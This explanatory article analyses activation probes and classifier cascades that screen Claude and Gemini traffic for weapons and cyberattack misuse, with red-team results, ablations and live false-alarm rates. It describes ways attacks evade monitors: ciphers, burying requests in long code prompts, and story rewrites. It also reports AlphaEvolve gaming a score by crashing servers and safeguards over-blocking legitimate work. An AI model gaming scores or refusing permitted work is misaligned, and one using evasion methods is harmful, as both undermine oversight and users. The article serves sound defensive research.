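Anthropic then replayed about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The team compared the probe with two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other about a third of that size. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model graded each reply, and an attack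 counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the classifier being tested never flagged it.

The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as many as the one tuned from Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, which would be roughly a hundred of the 7,000. The team also removed or changed parts of the design to find out which ones mattered:

- **Layers.** The probe did worse with activations from every second layer or every fourth layer than with all of them.
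- **Window.** Averaging over about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through.
- **Loss.** Dropping either the averaging or the softmax weights made the probe worse, and dropping both was worst of all. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) puts the damage from dropping either one at roughly a tripling of attack success.

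The 1.4% figure probably makes the probe look better than it is. The attacks were a fixed set, so nobody could adjust them to get past the probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who also replayed attacks, had warned that a probe might hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The same concern applies here. The scoring also counts a flag near the end of a reply as a successful defence, even if the user has already received most of the answer, and the team acknowledges that this may understate attack success. They also cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test does not cover the much longer prompts an attacker could write.

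### False alarms on harmless science

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, but they don't say by how much. The difference could easily be large without showing up in how they set thresholds. They had each classifier flag 0.1% of WildChat, which makes the classifiers equally strict on everyday conversation, but most of that conversation has nothing to do with laboratory science. A biologist could still get many more false alarms from the probe than from a text classifier.

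He and colleagues, a group that includes Cunningham and Wei, measured how well the design separates harmful from harmless biology. They trained both Anthropic's probe and a revised version on several open models and used two test sets. One combined the same 7,000 red-team exchanges with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other contained only conversations about biology, some of which broke the rules and some of which did not. These are the log-space AUROC scores on two of the models (the biology scores for Anthropic's design follow from the published averages over both sets):

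| Probe | Qwen3, attacks and everyday chat | Qwen3, biology only | Gemma 2, attacks and everyday chat | Gemma 2, biology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design | 86.7% | 35% | 94.2% | 47% |
| Revised design | 94.1% | 66.9% | 95.2% | 74.0% |

The score for Anthropic's design falls by half or more when all the conversations are about biology. The harmful examples also changed, and some of the drop may be because they are harder. But the revised design's score falls much less on the same data, so a good part of the drop comes from how the probe combines its evidence.

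He and colleagues blame the softmax weights, which concentrate the loss on the few highest-scoring windows, so the probe can learn to react to alarming words. Their copy of the probe flagged a novelist who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obvious a name for a fictional disease. Their main change is to average the eight highest window scores in an exchange and compute a single loss from that average. They also penalize uneven scores within harmless exchanges.

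The improvement is better established than the reason for it. He and colleagues argue that it comes from requiring several windows together to support a verdict of harmful. But each token falls within sixteen overlapping windows, so a single extreme token could still raise all eight of the highest window scores.

The fix is also partial. Most of the probes, including the revised one, still flagged questions about how to win *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. In chemistry, averaging eight windows gained only one or two points, little more than the variation between training runs. A fine-tuned language model also lost accuracy on harmless prompts that contained alarming words, so the weakness is not unique to probes.

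The choice of activations also improved results. Each layer of these models has two main components, attention and the MLP, which add their outputs to a running total passed from layer to layer. Researchers usually probe the total, but He and colleagues did better with the outputs of one component or the other, by as much as 12 points in chemistry.

### Why two classifiers beat one

When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged the probe's logit with an external classifier's, fewer attacks succeeded than with either alone:

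z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

The best pair combined the probe with the classifier tuned from Haiku 4.5. It beat the pair of two external classifiers, which costs more to run and did only modestly better than the stronger of them alone.

According to the team, averaging the two classifiers' logits helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose a system flags anything with a logit above 2. One attack gets 5 from the probe and 0 from the external classifier, and another gets 0 and 5. Either classifier alone would miss one of the attacks, but each attack averages 2.5, so the combined system catches both. Averaging would not help with an attack that both classifiers scored 0.

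To find out how similar the classifiers' mistakes were, the team ranked the jailbreak attempts by each classifier's score. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was lower than the correlation between the two external classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. This supports the team's explanation, at least for missed attacks. The comparison included only jailbreak attempts, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers also raise different false alarms.

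McKenzie and colleagues found similar evidence outside Anthropic. They probed Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, for conversations with serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. They averaged the probe's score with a language model's where the probe was least certain. The combination beat either one alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. Their target was much broader than misuse, so the result supports the general principle of combining scores more than Anthropic's particular numbers. In the 2025 study, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strong second stage alone, even without averaging. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the first stage was removing harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

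One plausible reason the mistakes differ is that the model has already decoded the text by the time the probe gets its activations. He and colleagues tested this with five ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not read. They used ordinary AUROC, the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On enciphered requests, the probes scored 57% to 67%. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probes scored 96% to 99% without retraining. A separate text classifier would have had to learn each cipher.

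The cipher result gives only limited support to Anthropic's claim that a model's internal representations are harder to manipulate than its output, because nobody designed those ciphers to fool a probe.

The ensemble results somewhat overstate how well each pair would do against new attacks, because the team chose α for each pair to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used to measure it. The effect is probably small for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since the team tuned only one number and equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

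### The final design

In the finished system, the probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second stage is an external classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the result is 1.55. A low enough classifier score can therefore clear an exchange that the probe scored as suspicious, but it has to outweigh the probe's score. In an ordinary cascade, the second stage's score alone determines the result. The team does not explain why it chose 0.55 when equal weights had worked nearly as well. The small difference may not matter much, since each classifier's influence also depends on how widely its logits vary.

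In the offline experiments, a cascade of this kind, with equal weights, let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier did when it checked everything. But that test used a probe for Sonnet 4, and the team had to train another for Sonnet 4.5, so neither that result nor the 1.4% measures the finished system. The evidence on the finished system comes from the shadow deployment and from human red-teamers whom Anthropic paid to attack it.

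## How Google tested probes on long and unfamiliar prompts

Anthropic cut its test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts prompts about fifty times as long, so an attacker can hide one harmful request among several software repositories. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on prompts of that length and on other kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use, and it turned out to be the main weakness of probes. Some designs that did well on short attacks missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Changing how the probe combines its token scores fixed most of that problem but did little against attacks rewritten as stories.

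### What the probes had seen before the test

The main experiments all concern prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The training set was small. Its published breakdown has 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short requests and 41 conversations that turn into attacks over several turns. The test covered nine kinds of prompt, four of them absent from both training and the choice of thresholds:

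| Test set | What it contains | In training? | Used to set thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Coding requests from real traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary long requests | The same, with whole code repositories attached | No | No |
| Hard benign cases, short | Security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | Yes | No |
| Hard benign cases, multi-turn | Security conversations that never turn malicious | Yes | No |
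| Short attacks | Harmful requests, labelled by security experts | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Conversations that start innocently and escalate | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests with repositories attached | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered with published tricks | No | No |
| Adaptive attacks | Short attacks rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No |

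Even within familiar categories, the prompts differed between training and testing. The ordinary training requests came from one Google product. The team set thresholds on non-coding requests from a second product, then tested on coding requests, which look more like cyberattacks.

To build the long prompts, the team took a short request, had Gemini recall related GitHub repositories, and joined their code to the request. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The team threw out 1,711 of its 2,147 long attacks because they reused requests from the training set.

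### How much each mistake counts

Kramár and colleagues ranked the classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard benign cases 2. The team wanted the probe to almost never flag ordinary users, who vastly outnumber attackers, but accepted an occasional flag on a borderline security question.

One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. This is less lenient towards attackers than it looks, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If ten requests in a million are attacks, one extra point of false alarms flags about 10,000 innocent requests, while ten extra points of misses let through one more attack.

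The published totals work out if each weight applies to the average for its category. The probe that the team selected for further experiments has average error rates of about 0.97% on ordinary requests, 9.1% on hard benign cases and 16.5% on attacks:

(50 × 0.97 + 2 × 9.1 + 5 × 16.5) / 57 ≈ 2.6%

The formula in the paper seems to apply the weights to each test set separately. That would give errors of about 4.2% for this probe and 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead of the published 2.64% and 2.04%. Flash has the lowest error either way.

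### Four ways to combine token scores

The simplest probe in the comparison gives each token a score and takes the mean. With xₜ for the activations at token t, w for the weights, and w·xₜ for the weighted sum from the toy example, a prompt of n tokens scores

f = (1/n) Σₜ w·xₜ

An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. A small neural network first condenses the activations at each token into a shorter list, yₜ. The probe then computes two numbers from that list: v·yₜ, which measures how harmful the token looks, and q·yₜ, which measures how much attention it deserves. A softmax turns the second number into a weight:

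f = Σₜ aₜ (v·yₜ),  where aₜ = exp(q·yₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·yₛ)

Anthropic's training loss also uses a softmax, but it weights positions by their harm scores. Google's attention probes learn the weights separately from the scores, so they can give a lot of weight to a token that looks harmless. They usually have ten "heads", each with its own q and v, and add up the results.

MultiMax, one of the new designs, drops the averaging. Each head h takes the highest score anywhere in the prompt:

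f = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of those averages. For one head,

rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, with j running from t − 9 to t,  and  f = maxₜ rₜ

This became the selected probe. McKenzie and colleagues had already used the maximum of rolling means, and Google added the attention weights.

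None of these rules requires the probe to go back over the prompt when a new token arrives. Even the attention average can be updated in place:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ)

Here vₙ₊₁ is the new token's harm score and β is its share of the total attention weight so far. Each head needs to store only its current average and the total weight.

### Fifty harmful tokens among 900,000

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −2, and a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens in a row. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, its mean score is −1.4, clearly above the −2 of an entirely harmless prompt. If it has 900,000 tokens, the mean is −1.9993. Ordinary variation between codebases would hide a difference that small.

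Attention weighting only delays the problem until prompts get longer. Suppose the probe has learned to give each harmful token about 148 times the weight of a harmless one, which requires a gap of 5 in q·yₜ. In the short prompt, the 50 harmful tokens get 89% of the weight and the score is 8.6. In the long prompt, they get less than 1% and the score falls to −1.9. Training only on short prompts would not push the probe to learn a larger gap.

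The maximum is 10 in both prompts, so it catches both attacks. Its trouble is with harmless text. If one harmless token in a million gets a freakishly high score, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of containing such a token. A 900,000-token prompt has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

Most harmless long prompts would then set off the probe. Each extra head adds another way for this to happen.

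A ten-token window still catches the attack, because some windows contain only harmful tokens and average 10. A window with one stray token scoring 10 and nine tokens scoring −2 averages only −0.8 if all ten have equal weight. The protection is weaker when the stray token has a high attention weight. If its weight were 148 times that of each other token, the window would average 9.3.

For simplicity, the example treats the filler as unaffected by the harmful request. In a real model, activations at later tokens depend on earlier ones and may carry some trace of the request.

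### What the main test found

The measured errors follow the pattern in the example. This table gives the results for the main designs and for three Gemini models that read the prompt as text and answer whether it is harmful:

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary long | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed adaptive attacks | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
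| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling window in training, maximum in use | 1.9% | 1.7% | 22.0% | 3.6% | 23.0% | 2.50% |
| Best design from automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
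| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |

The mean linear probe missed 99% of long attacks but only 14% of short ones, and the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and 10% of short ones. MultiMax missed almost no long attacks but flagged about 8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with twenty heads flagged 82%. The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

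The last row shows the running-average probe from Anthropic's 2025 study. It caught more multi-turn and adaptive attacks than anything else in the table, largely because it flagged so much, including the long prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Google did not test Anthropic's later design.

The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than Flash, and it flagged fewer of the hard benign cases (6.7% of the short ones, compared with 14.1% for Flash). Flash was better on multi-turn attacks, possibly because the probe had only 41 of them to train on, and much better on adaptive attacks. Flash also flagged fewer ordinary short requests (0.3%, compared with 0.7% for the probe).

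Kramár and colleagues report an overall error of 2.50% for a rolling-window probe that switches to the maximum when in use. This is better than Flash-Lite but worse than Flash and Pro, so it does not support their claim that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". Elsewhere they say that their best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the numbers better.

The sentence may be left over from an earlier scoring rule, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that rule, two rolling-window probes beat every Gemini model, with errors of 0.87% and 0.88% against Pro's 0.94%. (The probe named in the sentence scored 0.95%.) But the rule also led to thresholds so high that the selected probe missed 70% of adaptive attacks, which is why the team raised the weight. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to suit the weights they choose, while each Gemini model gave the same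 yes-or-no answers under both rules. The ranking therefore depends partly on how bad developers judge each kind of mistake to be.

### Attacks rewritten as stories

For the adaptive set, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a narrative containing the same request. Rewriting can easily make a request harmless, and a monitor should let harmless requests through. The team therefore had a language model judge whether Gemini's reply to the rewritten prompt was at least as harmful as the reply a Gemini without safety training gave to the original. An attack counted as successful only if it met this standard and got past the monitor.

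The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. The plain attention probe missed 43%, so the rolling window made almost no difference here, although it had helped a lot with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite research arguing that doing so may be impossible.

The final "adaptive" set is less adaptive than its name suggests, because each prompt comes from a single rewrite. In an earlier version, the attacking model had up to ten turns and received feedback after each one on whether it had got past the monitor and whether Gemini had complied. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts. The team then used automated search to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

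A 26% success rate is still a serious problem if the attacker can keep trying. If every request had the same chance, ten independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure is lower because some requests are harder than others, and repeated attempts at those mostly fail. But a skilled person could learn from failures in ways that this attacking model did not, so attackers could exceed both the 26% and the 42%.

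### Longer training or better designs

Training on long prompts also cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3% and gave it the lowest overall error of any probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, a single million-token prompt takes up about 8 gigabytes for one layer. The full training set does not fit in the memory of Google's chips, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training.

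A 22-fold increase in a small cost might be acceptable for a probe that a company trains once and then runs on all its traffic. The increase matters more when researchers compare thousands of designs, as Google did next.

The team used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. An early success was essentially MultiMax with a learned weight for each head, though AlphaEvolve had not been shown MultiMax. The final design takes both the highest and the lowest values across the prompt and uses learned gates to strengthen or weaken signals.

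AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap between the attention probe and perfect performance on the search's own measure, but closer to a quarter on the main test, where overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise, since a search that keeps the highest-scoring designs also keeps some that scored well by chance. The finished probe trained only on short prompts, but the search had used some long prompts to score designs. The AlphaEvolve probe's 4.8% miss rate on long attacks is therefore a less independent result than the selected probe's 3.0%.

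AlphaEvolve also exploited a loophole when the team used it to improve the attacks. The scoring counted a missing reply as a success, so some generated jailbreaks scored well by being so long that they crashed the servers. The team changed the scoring to count a missing reply as a failure.

### How firm the numbers are

The ranking among the best probes is close to random. A probe's final weights depend on random starting values, so the team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation data. They then estimated how often one design would beat another if they repeated the procedure. The selected probe would beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, but the AlphaEvolve design only 51%.

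The error bars around the overall scores are wide, and most of them overlap, including those for cascades that send uncertain prompts to a Gemini model. The probes' error bars show how much the result would change with another 100 training runs, whereas the Gemini models' error bars show the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of prompts. The probes' scores also have that second kind of uncertainty, but their error bars don't include it.

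Some of the test sets are small, so sampling error is not negligible. The published percentages imply that the selected probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%. The harmless multi-turn set appears to contain only 61 conversations. The gap between 3% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a few percentage points between two good classifiers may well be.

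The test may also have understated how well a linear probe can perform. On a separate group of public datasets, Google's linear probe had a median AUROC of 81%, compared with 94% for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier research, even though the two have essentially the same form. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. Better training might have reduced the linear probe's 99% miss rate somewhat, but the attention probe, which did not have this problem, failed on long prompts in much the same way.

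### What this implies for Gemini's live probes

Google says that these findings informed its live probes, so those probes probably use some remedy for long prompts. The error rates from the tests do not apply to the live probes, however. The selected probe falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or 7,000 per million, but in production Google can set a stricter threshold, send flagged prompts for a second check, or both. Traffic with less code should also trigger fewer flags.

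The long prompts were also artificial. Each consisted of one request and a lot of related code, whereas a long session with a coding agent contains tool results, corrections and many instructions from the user. The probes were applied only to prompts, so the experiments did not test whether a probe would detect malicious work that begins partway through a long answer.

It is also unclear whether the same design would be best for prompts about biological or chemical weapons. On the public datasets, which cover subjects such as ethics and news and have no shift between training and test data, the plain attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. The rolling window seems to have an advantage only on prompts much longer than those in training.

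He and colleagues tested Google's rolling-window probe on exchanges about chemical weapons. Its log-space AUROC was between 68% and 72% on three open models, while Anthropic's design scored between 73% and 79%. They found that both probes overreacted to alarming words, and they attribute this in Google's probe to its use of the maximum score across windows. But their exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the test did not cover the very long prompts that Google designed its probe for.

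### Other tests on unfamiliar data

Research outside the three companies has found the same weakness with much shorter prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) warned that near-perfect accuracy on familiar datasets overstated how well probes work. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Max Fomin of the security company Zenity held out each dataset in a group in turn, trained classifiers on the rest, and tested them on the one held out. AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than in tests on familiar data. The best threshold also varied widely between datasets, which is a problem for developers because they have to choose one before knowing what attackers will send.

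Classifiers that read the text directly are not always robust either. On unfamiliar data, one of the two commercial-style detectors in Fomin's comparison caught none of the harmful requests, and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts. A language model asked to judge the prompts caught between 11% and 93% of one type of attack, depending on the wording of its instructions. Google had found a smaller effect when it tried nine sets of instructions for its Gemini classifiers, where changing the wording mostly traded false alarms for misses. Flash-Lite also missed 55% of long attacks.

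Still, there is little evidence that access to activations makes a classifier more robust. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading activations across 15 models. When the data changed, a classifier based on word frequencies did better than Latent Guard, an earlier activation-based monitor, at ranking harmful prompts in every model. Other probes did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples.

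*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) partly supports using the mean. When harmless sentences were added to harmful prompts, a detector that averaged over tokens caught 81% of prompts with four added sentences but only 6% with eight. However, the average score levelled off well above that of harmless prompts, and with a new threshold the detector caught every prompt tested, even with 256 added sentences. So on prompts of moderate length, the misses can be due to the threshold rather than the probe. A new threshold probably would not be enough for a mean taken over 900,000 tokens, where there is far more filler.

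Google's long prompts also differ from short ones in both total length and the share of the text that is harmful. *LongGuard* (2026), a study of text classifiers, separates these effects by including a version in which the harmful passage repeats until it fills the whole prompt. If a classifier fails on that version, dilution cannot be the reason. A similar test would show whether the rolling window fixes failures caused by length as well as those caused by dilution.

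A small change to the prompt may improve any of these designs with little extra compute. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message. The probe reads the resulting activations, and the system discards the instruction before the model answers. On datasets left out of training, this raised AUROC by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points for MultiMax and 0.8 to 2.3 points for attention probes, depending on the model. Asking the model to sort messages into "A" and "B", without defining either, worked about as well as asking whether they were malicious. These gains are much smaller than the 8 to 16 points that Fomin had found classifiers lose on unfamiliar data.

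More training data may help further. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that larger probes trained on more examples detected sabotage by AI agents, even though the examples were a quite different set of false statements. The probes beat every text monitor that could see only the agents' actions. Deception by a model is a different target from misuse by a user, but the result suggests that Google's 3,175 training prompts may have been a limitation too.

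## What live traffic shows about false alarms

Offline tests measure how often a probe flags a chosen set of harmless prompts, but customers send a different mix. Anthropic has published one month of measurements on real traffic that report the probe's results separately from those of the classifier behind it. The probe escalated 5.5% of queries, and the whole system would have blocked 0.05%. Google's paper and OpenAI's system cards contain nothing comparable. But Anthropic's figures cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legitimate users have complained much more about safeguards against cyberattacks, and the companies have published only whole-system results for those safeguards.

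### A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran their finished system in shadow mode from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Out of every million queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 55,000 to the external classifier, and the combined score would have blocked about 500. Users would have seen no effect from more than 99% of the probe's flags. If the probe alone had determined what to block, at the same threshold, it would have stopped about one query in eighteen.

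In the team's previous cascade, a small language model screened traffic first and escalated about 10% of it. The probe escalated about half as much, though the two thresholds may not have been equally strict.

The paper also gives block rates for the three earlier systems:

| System | Block rate | Blocks per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (the 2025 design) | 0.073% | 730 |
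| One exchange classifier on all traffic | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 0.050% | 500 |

The final system blocks about a third less than the 2025 design, but about a third more than the exchange classifier and nearly 40% more than the cascade.

People usually quote the 87% drop Anthropic describes, from 0.38% with the original Constitutional Classifiers to 0.05%. But in the newer table, a system of that original design blocks only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop has nothing to do with probes. Some of it may come from how the two teams measured.

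Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, while Cunningham's team counted queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If conversations averaged five queries and none had more than one blocked, blocking 0.05% of queries would affect 0.25% of conversations. The teams also set different thresholds. Sharma's team allowed up to half a percentage point of extra false alarms on WildChat's multi-turn conversations, and up to 5% on its single-turn ones. Cunningham's team set the 2025 design to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

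The rows of the table are easier to compare with one another, but the conditions may still have differed. In red-teaming, the 2025 design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. If the team measured each system's block rate on traffic to the model it guarded in red-teaming, the users also differed.

### What 500 blocks per million could mean

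Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define their 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, whether harmful or not. In its post for general readers, Anthropic calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". That description would require someone to have sorted the blocked queries into harmful and harmless ones, which the researchers don't mention in their account of the shadow deployment.

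The difference matters because harmful queries are rare. Suppose one query in 100,000 is harmful, which makes ten in a million. Even if the system catches all ten, the other 490 of its 500 blocks are mistakes. In general,

share of blocks that are correct = recall × share of queries that are harmful / block rate

With perfect recall, that gives 1 × 0.001% / 0.05% = 2%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share of harmful queries, and the answer depends heavily on it:

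| Harmful queries per million (assumed) | Correct blocks, if the system catches them all | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% |
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 400 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The block rate limits false alarms to at most 500 per million queries, which is low for an ordinary user in any of these cases. If attacks are very rare, Anthropic's wording is nearly right numerically, but almost every block is a mistake.

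Uncertainty about how many queries are harmful also affects the comparison with the earlier cascade. The final system would block 140 more queries per million than the cascade. If only ten queries in a million are harmful, at least 130 of those extra blocks are false alarms. If several hundred are harmful, the extra blocks could all be attacks that the cascade missed.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show whose queries get blocked. Suppose 5,000 queries in a million concern laboratory biology or chemistry, and 450 of the 490 mistaken blocks fall on them. Then 9% of those queries would be mistakenly blocked, compared with about 0.004% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because the team's offline tests found that the probe flagged harmless science more often than the external classifiers did.

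Shadow mode also leaves out how people react to being blocked. A user whose harmless question gets blocked will often reword it and try again, and each attempt can add another block. The live rate could therefore be higher than the shadow rate even with the same users and thresholds.

### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a classifier fired, the system told the user and sent the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This figure isn't directly comparable to the shadow deployment's 0.05%, because a session can include dozens of requests and is counted if any one of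 them is flagged.

Security researchers complained immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent evaluators had similar trouble. On ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100%. The classifiers may have classified working from compiled code as reverse engineering.

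These reports do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary users, but Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Google's researchers, by contrast, weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks in their offline tests.

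The margin makes "false alarm" ambiguous. In a later post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and exploit development. The classifiers should block this too, although security professionals do it every day.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks "a large fraction" as part of the margin.
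- **Benign use**, such as debugging, secure coding and log analysis. Anthropic does not intend to block these and regards any block as a likely false positive.

By this standard, a classifier that blocks a penetration tester's authorised work is working correctly, unless the tester has an exemption. But blocking Suiche's request for secure code would count as a false positive by Anthropic's own standard.

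False alarms then increased. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, after Amazon researchers reported a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the model returned on 1 July, the company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the new classifier gave programmers more false alarms while preventing little harm.

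### Two figures for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July with less restrictive cyber classifiers. The evidence most often cited for the change comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which reports results on Frontier-Bench. This benchmark has 74 difficult tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and computer-aided design. Anthropic ran its own models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on it:

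| Model | Calls to the model that classifiers flagged | Attempts affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |

Nobody was attempting an attack, so the base-rate problem does not arise and every flag interrupted legitimate work. Some of that work may have fallen into categories that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The flags probably lowered Fable 5's score, because flagged calls went to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7% on its own.

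The 42% does not estimate how often customers were blocked, because Frontier-Bench has far more advanced science and engineering than ordinary traffic. The count also covers all of Fable 5's safety classifiers, including the biology classifier, which was still extremely broad at the time. Anthropic does not give a separate count for cybersecurity.

Fable 5's flags were concentrated in long attempts. The flagged 26% of attempts contained 42% of all calls, so they must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the rest. Longer tasks give the classifiers more chances to fire, but these attempts may also have been longer because the weaker fallback model needed more steps. Agents face an added risk because the checks cover everything the model reads. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that a file, a search result or the output of a connected tool can set off a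 fallback. A harmless instruction can thus trigger one because of text the user did not write.

The second figure is a forecast from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The company expects the model's cyber classifiers to intervene around 85% less often than Fable 5's, based on testing rather than live use. The expected drop reflects both better classification and a change of policy. Anthropic now lets Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocks searches of compiled programs, penetration testing and exploit writing. Interventions would therefore fall even if the classifiers made as many mistakes as before.

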